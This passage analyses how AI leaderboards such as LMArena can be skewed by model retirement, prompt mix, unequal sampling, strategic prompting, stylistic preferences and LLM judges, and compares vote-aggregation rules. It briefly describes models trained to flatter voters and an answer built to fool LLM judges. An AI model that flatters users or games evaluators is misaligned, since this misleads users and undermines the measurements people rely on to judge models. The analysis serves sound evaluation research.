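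Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models but allowed only some pairs to meet, and the resulting ranking put four models in the wrong places. Arena's models are unlikely to split into groups with no battles linking them, because LMArena still counts the battles of retired models. A new model and one that left two years ago are therefore connected through models that met both.

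But those connecting battles come from different periods, and users' prompts have changed. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The operator can also change the mix of prompts. When LMArena began counting votes from converted direct chats in May 2026, the share of coding prompts rose.

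Suppose three models compete for two periods, with 100 votes per pair in each:

| Pair | First period, mostly writing | Second period, mostly coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B against A | 52–48 | 52–48 |
| A against C | 80–20 | 50–50 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 80–20 |

If all three models stay, B has 244 wins, A has 226 and C has 130, which puts B about 22 points ahead of A. If the operator instead retires C after the first period, B can't improve its record against C, while A keeps its 80–20 result from the writing prompts. A then leads B by about 39 points, even though B won their direct battles in both periods.

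A's 39-point lead comes from a ranking that weights every pair equally. Without those weights, A would lead by only 17 points. The weights increase the error because they give less influence to the pair still being compared and more to the outdated results against C. Dropping C's battles would put B back in front. LMArena keeps such battles because they make the scores more precise, which is a good reason as long as the prompts don't change much.

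Singh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Retiring one model halfway through changed the rank of all four. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that retiring a model can change the ranking, but not how large the effect is on the real leaderboard.

### What the audit found

Singh and colleagues also measured each model's sampling rate, which is the share of a day's Chatbot Arena battles in which it appears. Between January and March 2025, the highest daily rate for a single model was 34% at both Google and OpenAI, 22% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka, a small startup.

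Daily maxima exaggerate the typical rate. The researchers collected about 5,800 battles at roughly 150 a day, which would take about 40 days. By chance, a model with a steady rate of 25% would reach about 33% on the highest of those days. But chance can't explain a tenfold gap between providers. Extra battles don't raise a model's score by themselves, but they narrow its confidence interval and give its provider more user prompts to learn from.

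The audit also found that 205 of 243 public models had been "silently deprecated", meaning their sampling rates had fallen to nearly zero without notice. The operators' official list of retired models had only 47 names, so at least 158 of the silently deprecated models, which is most of the public models, were missing from it.

About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models were inactive or officially retired, compared with 80% of proprietary models. This gap is much smaller than the gap in sampling rates.

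The published criteria for retiring models were hard to check. A model could be retired after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in its series "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that "same series" is undefined, that prices vary between hosts, and that "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. They suggest retiring the bottom 30% of models in each category (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) once their scores have settled.

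#### Arena's answer and its current rules

In its reply to the audit, Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. The largest laboratories often have several of the best models, so they got more battles. Arena's reason is plausible, but active sampling has a different aim, which is to measure the models as precisely as possible. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena used its own active sampling rule.

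In May 2025, LMArena published its sampling weights: 5 for a new model until it had 3,000 votes, 3 for a model in the top ten, and 1 for most others. In an arena with 100 models, five of them new and outside the top ten, a new model would appear in about 7% of battles, a top-ten model in 4% and any other in 1.4%.

In April 2026, Arena described its sampling of models for battles as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more battles for new and leading models. The current policy keeps the adjustments but drops the examples, so readers can no longer tell which models benefit. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

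Retirements have been easier to follow since June 2025, when Arena began publishing a list of the models it has withdrawn from battles. Its current grounds for retiring a model include that the model is no longer publicly accessible, that a newer one exists in the same series, and that several providers offer cheaper and strictly better models. These are only examples, and Arena reserves a general right to retire models.

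The policy also states that the weights keep the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This is reasonable for pairs of models that keep meeting under the same mix of prompts, but it doesn't hold for retired models when the prompts change, as the example with A, B and C shows.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Anyone can change the mix of prompts on purpose. Fleisig and colleagues use the term "strategic prompting" for when a manipulator asks only the kind of question that the target model answers well and then votes honestly. The manipulator doesn't have to identify the models, because the target will give the better answer more often. Tests for unusual voters do little to catch this, since the votes agree with what other people would have chosen.

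Suppose A and B have met on 950 English prompts and 50 Hungarian ones. A won 48% of the English battles and 80% of the Hungarian ones, so B leads by 504 to 496. If they meet on 50 more Hungarian prompts and A again wins 80%, A leads by 536 to 514. About 14 extra prompts would probably have been enough. A real arena would need far more Hungarian prompts, because A and B rarely meet, but A's Hungarian battles against other models would also help it.

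Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the same Arena votes as their other attacks. For each of the 55 models, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Ranks began to change after about 500 prompts were added, or 0.5% of the data. On Arena's much larger text leaderboard, the same share would be about 25,000 prompts.

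Combined with planted entries, the method raised one model by 45 places, although only nine models rose by more than ten.

The language results probably overstate what new prompts would achieve. Fleisig and colleagues accepted any language with at least 20 battles, and 20 battles can include at most 40 of the 55 models. A model's rank in such a language depends heavily on luck, and copying the battles thousands of times preserves the effect of that luck. Their own analysis fits this explanation, because the strongest predictor of a large gain was a small number of battles in the model's best language.

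Luck probably doesn't explain all of the gains. When prompts were grouped by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, the largest gain was still 14 places. These groups are much broader than Croatian or Scots prompts, and harder for an operator to notice.

LMArena's filter for repeated prompts only detects identical text, so a thousand different questions in Hungarian would pass. An unusual increase in one language may also have an innocent cause. Chinese prompts, presumably from users who just wanted answers in Chinese, reached 16.4% of the total in March 2024, when Chatbot Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

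#### Weighting groups of prompts

Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. A manipulator then gains nothing by adding more prompts to one group with the same win rate. An operator could also fix each group's share in advance, as pollsters do when they weight a sample to match the population. In the example, A's win rate against B would be:

| Weighting | Original prompts | With 50 more Hungarian prompts |
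| --- | --- | --- |
| Every vote equal | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Both languages equal | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| English 95%, Hungarian 5% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

Equal weighting stops the manipulation, but it puts A far ahead even without any manipulation, because the 5% of prompts in Hungarian now have half the influence. Each Hungarian vote counts as much as 19 English ones, so false votes in Hungarian would be especially effective. Fixed shares avoid both problems in this example, but the operator has to choose the shares. The operator could base them on past usage, though that may already include manipulated prompts and will become outdated as users change.

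Someone also has to define the groups. Scots could count as a language or as a kind of English, and a Hungarian coding question could belong under Hungarian or coding. In October 2025, LMArena narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the change to votes it had already collected. The new definition may well be better, but an operator who can redefine groups after seeing the votes can also choose the definition that favours a particular model. Manipulators can also adapt by choosing the Hungarian questions on which their target does best.

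Fleisig and colleagues also propose a version of Bradley-Terry without fixed groups. It replaces each model's strength in a battle with a sum over similar prompts and answers, so many similar battles have less effect than the same number of varied ones. They present it as a theoretical idea, without test results, and the operator would still have to choose how to measure similarity.

### When the organiser has a favourite

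*Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, a 2021 survey by Warut Suksompong, reviews research on how much an organiser can influence the result of a tournament just by arranging the matches. In the standard problem, the organiser knows who would beat whom and looks for a knockout bracket that a chosen entrant would win.

Suppose there are eight entrants. H would beat everyone except G. A would beat only B, C and D. C would also beat E, and D would beat F and G. An organiser who wants A to win can arrange this bracket:

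| Round | Matches | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First round | A–B, C–E, D–F, G–H | A, C, D, G |
| Semi-finals | A–C, D–G | A, D |
| Final | A–D | A |

Without anyone losing on purpose, A wins the title although it would lose to four of its seven rivals, and H is eliminated in the first round although it would beat six of its seven. Eight entrants can be arranged in only 315 different brackets, so the organiser could try them all. With 16 entrants there are about 639 million, and in general, finding a bracket that a chosen entrant would win is NP-hard. But it is often easy to make a favourite win. A winning bracket always exists if the favourite would beat at least half the field and everyone who beats the favourite would lose to someone the favourite beats.

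A public random draw takes the choice of pairings away from the organiser. An arena already draws its pairs at random, but its operator sets the probabilities. Scores are close near the top of the list, so the operator's choices about model retirement or prompt groups could also decide which model ranks first.

Some of the companies affected pay Arena to evaluate their models. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers, and Arena ranks models from all four. The $100 million in annualised revenue comes from this evaluation service, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The figure was $30 million in January, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

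The paid service started in September 2025, so it can't explain the unequal sampling that Singh and colleagues found in early 2025. But the research project had earlier financial ties. *Chatbot Arena* lists Google and Microsoft among the project's supporters in its acknowledgments.

LMArena has promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space", and some of its rules limit favouritism. Once it starts testing a public model, it can't stop the test and has to publish the score, so a customer can't withdraw the model if it is doing badly. It also records changes to its methods in a public changelog.

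The operator doesn't always explain in the changelog why it recalculates scores. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, and gave no reason in the entry. It may have had a good one, such as a change to the model, but readers can't judge it.

Singh and colleagues ask the operator to publish regularly which models it tested, which it retired and how often each was paired with the others. Monthly counts for every pair and prompt category would let outsiders check for favouritism in the pairings without revealing anything about individual users. Arena's policy includes no commitment to publish such counts. It also doesn't mention the paid service, so readers can't tell whether the people who sell evaluations have any say over sampling, filters or retirements.

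## Training models to please the voters

A provider can raise its model's rank without false votes or planted entries by training it to give the kind of answers voters like. Some of what voters like is real quality, but they also favour long, neatly formatted and flattering answers, and a provider can train for those too.

No rule for counting votes can correct this. Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40. Voters may have chosen A because its answers were more often right, or because they were longer. The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the votes must produce the same ranking. A strategy-proof rule wouldn't help, because these voters already vote sincerely. The operator needs more information to tell the two cases apart, such as how long the answers were or which were correct.

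Using better-qualified voters may not be enough. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that these judges were too lenient on factual errors.

### Learning from arena data

To train a model for voters' tastes, a provider needs to know what voters ask and which answers they choose. Singh and colleagues use battle counts to estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Under its current policy, Arena shares conversation data with providers that test unreleased models, "to help them improve their models". Smaller providers can use public releases, such as the 140,000 conversations announced in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

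Old prompts are a good guide to new ones. Of the prompts Chatbot Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. LMArena has a filter for repeated prompts, so exact repeats probably matter less than the general similarity between one month's prompts and the next's.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data can help. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from arena users. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer in place of human voters.

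| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | The same on the Elo scale | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 205 points behind | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 51 points behind | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 1 point behind | 65.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first 30%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the arena. This is only partly convincing, because a model can become much better at answering people's questions without knowing more facts, and MMLU wouldn't detect that. Conversations from a different group of users would have been a better test.

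The arena's users are not typical of everyone who might use a model. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 arena prompts that contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

They regard the gain as a lower bound, since they trained each mix only once and didn't try to optimise the training. But the model without arena data was far behind its opponent, so it had much more to gain than a leading model, whose provider has probably trained it on similar conversations already. The result also depends on the quality of the data that the arena examples replaced.

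Another weakness is that the judge is GPT-4o rather than human voters. ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with rankings from human votes, but this doesn't guarantee that a given change in training would improve a model's results equally with both. Some of the gain could come from answers that GPT-4o scores more highly than human voters would.

### Correcting for style

The operator can observe the style of each answer, which gives it information that the votes lack. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

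P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, as before. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is a coefficient that shows how strongly that feature sways voters. The computer estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from all the battles. The first version used four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the difference is

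z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

before a final rescaling that makes the coefficients comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra words matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 words, but hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520.

For example, suppose that models A and B are equally good, but voters pick the longer answer 60% of the time. A's answer is longer in 80 of 100 battles. A wins 48 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20, for a total of 56, which puts it 42 points ahead under plain Bradley-Terry. B also wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is longer, so a fit with style control attributes A's whole lead to length and gives the models equal strengths.

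If A's answers were always longer than B's, no one could separate the two effects using only the battles between them. The estimate of how much length matters would have to come from other models' battles, where length might matter more or less.

LMSYS found that length had by far the largest effect:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
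| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 Elo points. The same increase in all four features gains 56 points, as much as the gap between first and twentieth place on Arena in 2026.

The coefficient for lists more than triples when length is left out, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. If the operator doesn't measure a feature, part of its effect can likewise end up in the coefficients for measured features and part in the models' estimated strengths.

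The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models that fell, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, apparently owed much of their rank to style. Other arenas have adopted the idea, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

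#### What the correction misses

A provider can move on to features that the operator doesn't measure. *Sentiment Control* describes how Arena tried to catch up by also measuring the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. Arena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena adjusted for emojis and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

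Flattery is harder to measure than cheerfulness. An answer can flatter users by calmly agreeing with a mistaken opinion, which nobody can detect without reading what the user wrote. Gemini was told to ignore the user's messages and judge only the tone of the answers, so it would rate this kind of flattery as neutral.

The opposite problem is that style control can remove credit a model deserves, because style can be part of quality. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena suspects is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. For those users, a rude answer is a good one. Likewise, a solution to a reasoning problem may be long because it shows the steps, which can also make it more likely to be right.

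LMSYS acknowledges that it can't distinguish these cases with past votes alone, and it planned randomised trials. An operator could, for instance, show some users an answer in plain text and others the same text with formatting. That would isolate the effect of formatting. The effect of length is much harder to isolate, because it's hard to change an answer's length without changing its content.

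Style also affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so LMArena went back to plain Bradley-Terry by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025.

Style control can even create a new way to raise a score, because its coefficient is an average over all models and prompts. Suppose shortening answers by one unit normally lowers a model's score by 43 points, which the correction adds back. If a provider finds a way to shorten its answers by the same amount and loses only 20 points in votes, its corrected score rises by 23. The change may be a real improvement that gives users the same substance in fewer words, but the provider could also cut only warnings and caveats whose absence voters rarely notice.

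#### False votes still count

Style control doesn't protect against false votes. A manipulator chooses the winner for reasons unrelated to style, so the statistical fit mostly counts those votes as evidence that the model is strong.

Min and colleagues measured an average gain of about four places on a length-corrected leaderboard, but the gains differed greatly between models. Three of the four targets gained about two places each, compared with three on the ordinary leaderboard. The fourth, Vicuna-7B, gained about ten instead of six or seven. They suggest that a manipulator could do even better by choosing prompts for which both answers have a similar length, since the false vote then can't be attributed to a difference in length.

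### When a model casts the votes

Some leaderboards, including ArenaHard, use a language model as the judge. This prevents voting by fake accounts and makes a test cheap enough to repeat often. However, a provider that knows which judge the operator uses can privately test answers on it until it finds which kinds of answers score well, which it can't do with a changing crowd of human voters.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested well-known automatic benchmarks with a program that gave the same answer to every question. The answer was written to confuse the judge, and the program achieved high win rates. Because the program had no ability to answer the questions, its win rates came entirely from weaknesses in the judges.

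Judges can also be unreliable when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave, and found no correlation between them. Optimising for such a judge could therefore raise a model's rank without improving anything else. The judges in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and giving the same answer to every prompt may no longer earn a high score from a current judge. But a stronger judge can still have predictable preferences, and a provider can train a model to satisfy them with ordinary answers.

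Arena now uses a language model as a judge for part of its ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. According to LMArena's changelog, in October 2026 the judge replaced simple rules that decided whether an agent's command-line use had failed. The rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, so the judge may well be more accurate. The change shifted many models' scores.

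How the operator turns such judgments into a score matters just as much. Until September 30, 2026, Arena's score for "steerability" counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent therefore had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and it got no credit for being right the first time. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge.

### An arms race between providers

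A provider that would rather spend its money on general improvements may still feel forced to train for the leaderboard if its rivals do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this as a game. The paper is about benchmarks with fixed test questions, but much of its reasoning also applies to arenas.

The operator moves first and announces how it will test the models. Each provider then decides how much to spend on training that helps only with this test. A model's score depends on its underlying quality and on this special training, which has diminishing returns. The provider's payoff is

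reward for the model's rank − cost of the special training

Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing only its own spending. They first show that the ranking is correct in any such equilibrium. A better model needs less special training to reach any given score, so if the weaker model's provider found it worthwhile to pay to stay ahead, the better model's provider would find it worthwhile to pay to overtake it.

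If ties go to the better model, no provider spends anything in equilibrium on training its model to please voters. The lowest-ranked model gets the same reward whatever its score, so its provider has no reason to pay for this training. The next model up can then keep its rank without the training, so its provider stops paying too, and the same argument applies to each model up to first place.

But such an equilibrium often doesn't exist. Suppose A would score 80 and B 79 without special training, each extra point costs 2 units of money, and first place is worth 10. B can overtake A for slightly more than 2. A responds, and the two keep outbidding each other. B will never pay more than 10, so it won't go above 84. Once A reaches 84, at a cost of 8, B stops paying. But then A no longer needs its special training and stops too, so B can again overtake it for slightly more than 2.

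If first place were worth less than 2, neither would start. In general, an equilibrium exists exactly when, at every rank, overtaking the next model up costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. The abstract's claim that current benchmarks have no equilibrium is broader than the theorem, which proves this only where overtaking is profitable. The theorem also does not rule out equilibria in which providers choose their spending at random.

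The condition for an arms race probably holds near the top of Arena's list, where models are close together and a higher rank brings publicity. But the theory assumes that luck doesn't affect scores and that providers know the quality of each other's models, and neither is true of an arena. Chen and colleagues leave those complications for future work.

Many benchmarks combine several datasets, so a provider also has to choose which ones to train for. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets as voters and the models as candidates. Training on a dataset then resembles bribing a voter to rank a candidate higher, which social choice theorists already study as shift bribery.

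Competition for the same voters may also make models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that ranking by the ordinary win rate can lead providers to build similar models, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise.

### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues propose that the operator give every model the same special training before testing it, a method they call tune-before-test. Providers that haven't trained for the test then catch up with those that have, because the latter gain little from the operator's training. Further special training also becomes less worthwhile, because every model is closer to its best possible performance.

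With enough tuning by the operator, overtaking costs more than it is worth at every rank. It is then an equilibrium for developers to spend nothing, and the ranking is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that more tuning never makes overtaking easier, so the operator can't undo this result by tuning too much.

To estimate the effect, the researchers trained five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. They used model size as a stand-in for quality. Without prior tuning, 18 extra training steps would have been enough for one model to overtake another. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would have taken 384,668. The second figure is a very long extrapolation from curves fitted to training runs of at most about 3,000 steps. But even a small fraction of it would be far more training than the 18 steps needed without prior tuning.

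*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the same idea more widely, to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. A model's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another before tuning, but the rankings agreed much more closely afterward, and a single number per model then explained nearly all the scores. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from differences in preparation, though it doesn't prove that that number measures what users care about.

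#### What the operator would need

The operator needs to be able to train every model. That is easy with open-weight models, but the provider of a closed model would have to hand over its weights or offer a tuning service. The operator also has to pay for the training and find suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that needs no training data for the task. On two mathematics benchmarks, this method brought the rankings closer together about as well as ordinary tuning did.

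A tuned model is also a different product from the one people can use. Zhang and colleagues recommend making tuning a standard part of testing, but they still consider direct tests useful for showing how well a model works as released. Someone choosing a chatbot mostly wants to know that, but a company that plans to train a model further may learn more from the ranking after tuning.

An arena's operator could tune every model on the same sample of past conversations before visitors vote. This would reduce advantages like the one Singh and colleagues measured for providers that receive more arena data. But the operator would have to tune about 300 models, and visitors would judge versions that nobody can use elsewhere, which conflicts with Arena's policy of listing only publicly available models.

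It also would not change what voters like. If they prefer long and flattering answers, tuning on their past choices would teach every model to write that way. The theory defines quality as whatever makes a model score higher after equal preparation, so if a model were still better at pleasing voters after that preparation, this would count as quality too.

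## Aggregation rules compared

Bradley-Terry ranks models by their results against all their opponents, so which of two models ranks higher can depend on votes about other models, or on which other models are included. Given the same votes, other rules produce a different order, and each resists some of these effects.

### Four models and a cycle

Suppose voters have compared each pair of four models, P, Q, R and S, 100 times. Each row shows how many votes a model won against each of the others.

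| | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Against S | Total wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | – | 55 | 55 | 44 | 154 |
| Q | 45 | – | 57 | 58 | 160 |
| R | 45 | 43 | – | 80 | 168 |
| S | 56 | 42 | 20 | – | 118 |

P beats Q, Q beats S, S beats P, and R loses to both P and Q, so no model beats all the others. Bradley-Terry still puts R first because R has the most wins overall. Its lead comes from beating S 80–20.

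Under the Copeland rule, P and Q share first place because each beats two rivals.

Ranked pairs starts with the largest majorities. It accepts R over S (80 votes), Q over S (58), Q over R (57) and S over P (56). P is now last, so the rule rejects P's two 55–45 wins. The final order is Q, R, S, P.

The Kemeny rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Here that order is P, Q, R, S, which contradicts 251 of the 600 votes. The order from ranked pairs contradicts 259 and puts P last instead of first.

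A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability of winning, chosen so that no rival would beat a randomly drawn winner more than half the time. Here the probabilities are 73% for P, 15% for R, 12% for S and zero for Q, because a draw from the other three beats Q 51.7% of the time. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating all models with a nonzero probability as a top tier. Here that tier would include S, which has the fewest wins.

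The next table shows how the winner depends on S, on an exact copy of S, and on a few votes. The last column gives the fewest votes that would have to switch sides in the four-model contest to change the result.

| Rule | P, Q and R only | With S | With S and a copy of S | Switched votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | P | R | R | 5 |
| Copeland | P | P and Q tie | Q | 5 |
| Ranked pairs | P | Q | Q | 2 |
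| Kemeny | P | P | Q | 5 |
| Maximal lottery | P | P, R or S | P, R or S | 3 |

Without S, P beats both of its rivals and wins under every rule. R's provider could therefore gain first place under Bradley-Terry by adding S, and Q's provider could do the same under ranked pairs. Ranked pairs is independent of clones, but that property doesn't prevent this because S isn't a clone of anything.

Kemeny ranks P first until someone adds a copy of S. Putting P first then contradicts two wins over P, one by S and one by its copy, so the order with Q first disagrees less with the pairwise results. The copy doesn't affect the result under ranked pairs, and the maximal lottery splits S's 12% probability between the two versions.

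The rules also differ in which votes change the result. Under Bradley-Terry, switching five votes from R to Q puts Q first. Under ranked pairs, switching two votes from S to P is enough to change the winner, because it makes S's win over P smaller than P's wins. In the maximal lottery, switching three votes from P to Q removes R from the top tier and raises Q's chance of winning from zero to 37.5%. With other vote counts, ranked pairs could easily be the most stable of the five rules.

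### When one model beats all the others

Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all choose the Condorcet winner, the model that beats every other model head to head, if there is one. A planted entry can displace that model only by beating it head to head. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, these rules would have kept B first. But the guarantee doesn't cover lower places, which providers also care about.

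There is some evidence that arenas often have a Condorcet winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in a set of Chatbot Arena votes, although the results overall didn't fit a single order. In LMArena data that Khalaf and colleagues used, the maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a 100% chance of being chosen, which is possible only if no other model beat it.

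When models are close in strength, however, chance can easily hide a Condorcet winner. Suppose the best model beats second place 50.4% of the time, and its win rate rises evenly to 58% against twentieth place. With 67 votes per pair, about the average in Arena's public data, it would win all 19 of its pairwise contests only about 0.3% of the time. Even with 1,000 votes per pair, it would do so only about 22% of the time. Bradley-Terry works better with few votes, which is probably the best argument for keeping it.

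The rules also differ in how much computing they need. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the work grows with the square of the number of models for Copeland and with its cube for ranked pairs. An exhaustive search for the Kemeny order must compare every possible order, and there are 3.6 million even for ten models. Linear programming, a standard method, finds a maximal lottery quickly.

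Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries partly because these lotteries also satisfy population consistency, which means that if two separate groups of voters produce the same winner, combining the groups doesn't change it. No non-random rule can both guarantee this and always choose a Condorcet winner. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove every model in the top tier, compute a new lottery for the remaining models, and repeat. They ran this method and Copeland on Chatbot Arena data.

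### How the mix of users changes a lottery

A maximal lottery can change abruptly when the users change. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, model J beats K and K beats L, each by 80–20, among both English and Spanish speakers. J also beats L by 80–20 among English speakers but loses to it by the same margin among Spanish speakers.

When 49% of the votes are in English, J and L each have a 49.5% chance and K has 1%. At 51%, J's chance rises to 100%. Someone could therefore remove L from the top tier by adding a few English prompts and voting honestly.

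Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery that keeps the groups separate. It sets each model's chance of being drawn so that the lowest win rate, across all groups and rivals, is as high as possible. Here it gives J a two-thirds chance and K a one-third chance. The drawn model wins at least 40% of the time against any rival in either language, whereas J alone wins only 20% against L in Spanish. Adding English prompts doesn't change the result as long as the win rates within each language stay the same.

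When LMArena votes were divided into four language groups, the robust lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding copies of a model leaves other models' chances unchanged, as long as no copy does better than the original against any opponent.

The operator still has to choose the groups, as with any method that weights prompts by language. Since the worst case may come from a small group, a few false votes in that group could change the whole result. Khalaf and colleagues study natural variation among users, so their results don't show how hard such an attack would be.

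### Soft Condorcet optimisation

Soft Condorcet optimisation is a faster approximation to Kemeny. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give each model a rating θ between a fixed minimum and maximum, and look for the ratings that minimise the sum, over every ordered pair of models a and b, of

(votes for a over b) × 1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ))

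If a's rating is well above b's, a vote for a adds almost nothing to the sum and a vote for b adds almost 1. The total is then close to the number of votes the order contradicts, which is what Kemeny minimises. The constant τ sets how sharp the step between 0 and 1 is. In the four-model example, with ratings from 0 to 100 and τ = 1, the best ratings put P first.

This formula should reduce the influence of very surprising votes. In the Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for a vote keeps growing as the gap between the two models widens. Here the penalty never exceeds 1 and hardly changes once the two ratings are far apart. Votes between close rivals still matter a great deal. Nobody seems to have measured how many false votes an attack on this rule would take.

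Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating at the best solution. However, the usual method of finding that solution, which improves the ratings in small steps, can get stuck at a worse one. In tests on 12,680 sets of votes from elections, sports and other sources, this method put the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of the cases that had one when there were 500 candidates or fewer, and in 56% when there were more. For contests with up to ten candidates, it ordered at most 4.3% of pairs, on average, differently from Kemeny's method.

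In simulated tournaments with 20 players, the method came closer to the true order than the other methods when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. It also predicted results slightly better than Elo in the seven-player board game Diplomacy. Of the 21 pairs of players in each game, Elo ranked an average of 8.34 in the wrong order and the new method 8.10. An arena with new models also has many pairs with few votes, so the method seems worth testing there.

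### Ratings that ignore repeated prompts

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, scores each model by its average result against an equilibrium mix of opponents. If the payoffs are win margins, that mix is a maximal lottery. In the four-model example, P, R and S tie and Q comes last. Adding a copy of a model only splits that model's share of the mix between the copies, so no score changes.

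Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the idea to models and tasks. One player chooses a model, and an opponent chooses the task on which that model does worst. In a 2023 paper, Lanctot and colleagues object that the resulting ranking can depend on a handful of hard tasks and ignore the rest. The method also requires scores on different tasks to be comparable.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to three players. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task and earns more when the task separates the two models. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a lottery over the three players' choices in which no player would gain, on average, by committing to one fixed choice. A model's deviation rating is the change in average payoff a player in that equilibrium would get from committing to that model, so it is never above zero.

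There can be many such equilibria, so the algorithm has to choose among them:

1. Find the lottery that makes the highest rating of any model or task as low as possible.
2. Fix the ratings that have reached this limit.
3. Repeat with the remaining models and tasks until every rating is fixed.

Each round is a linear program that fixes at least one rating. A copied model or task only repeats an existing condition, so it can't change the other ratings. A new entry that behaves like a mixture of existing ones can't change them either.

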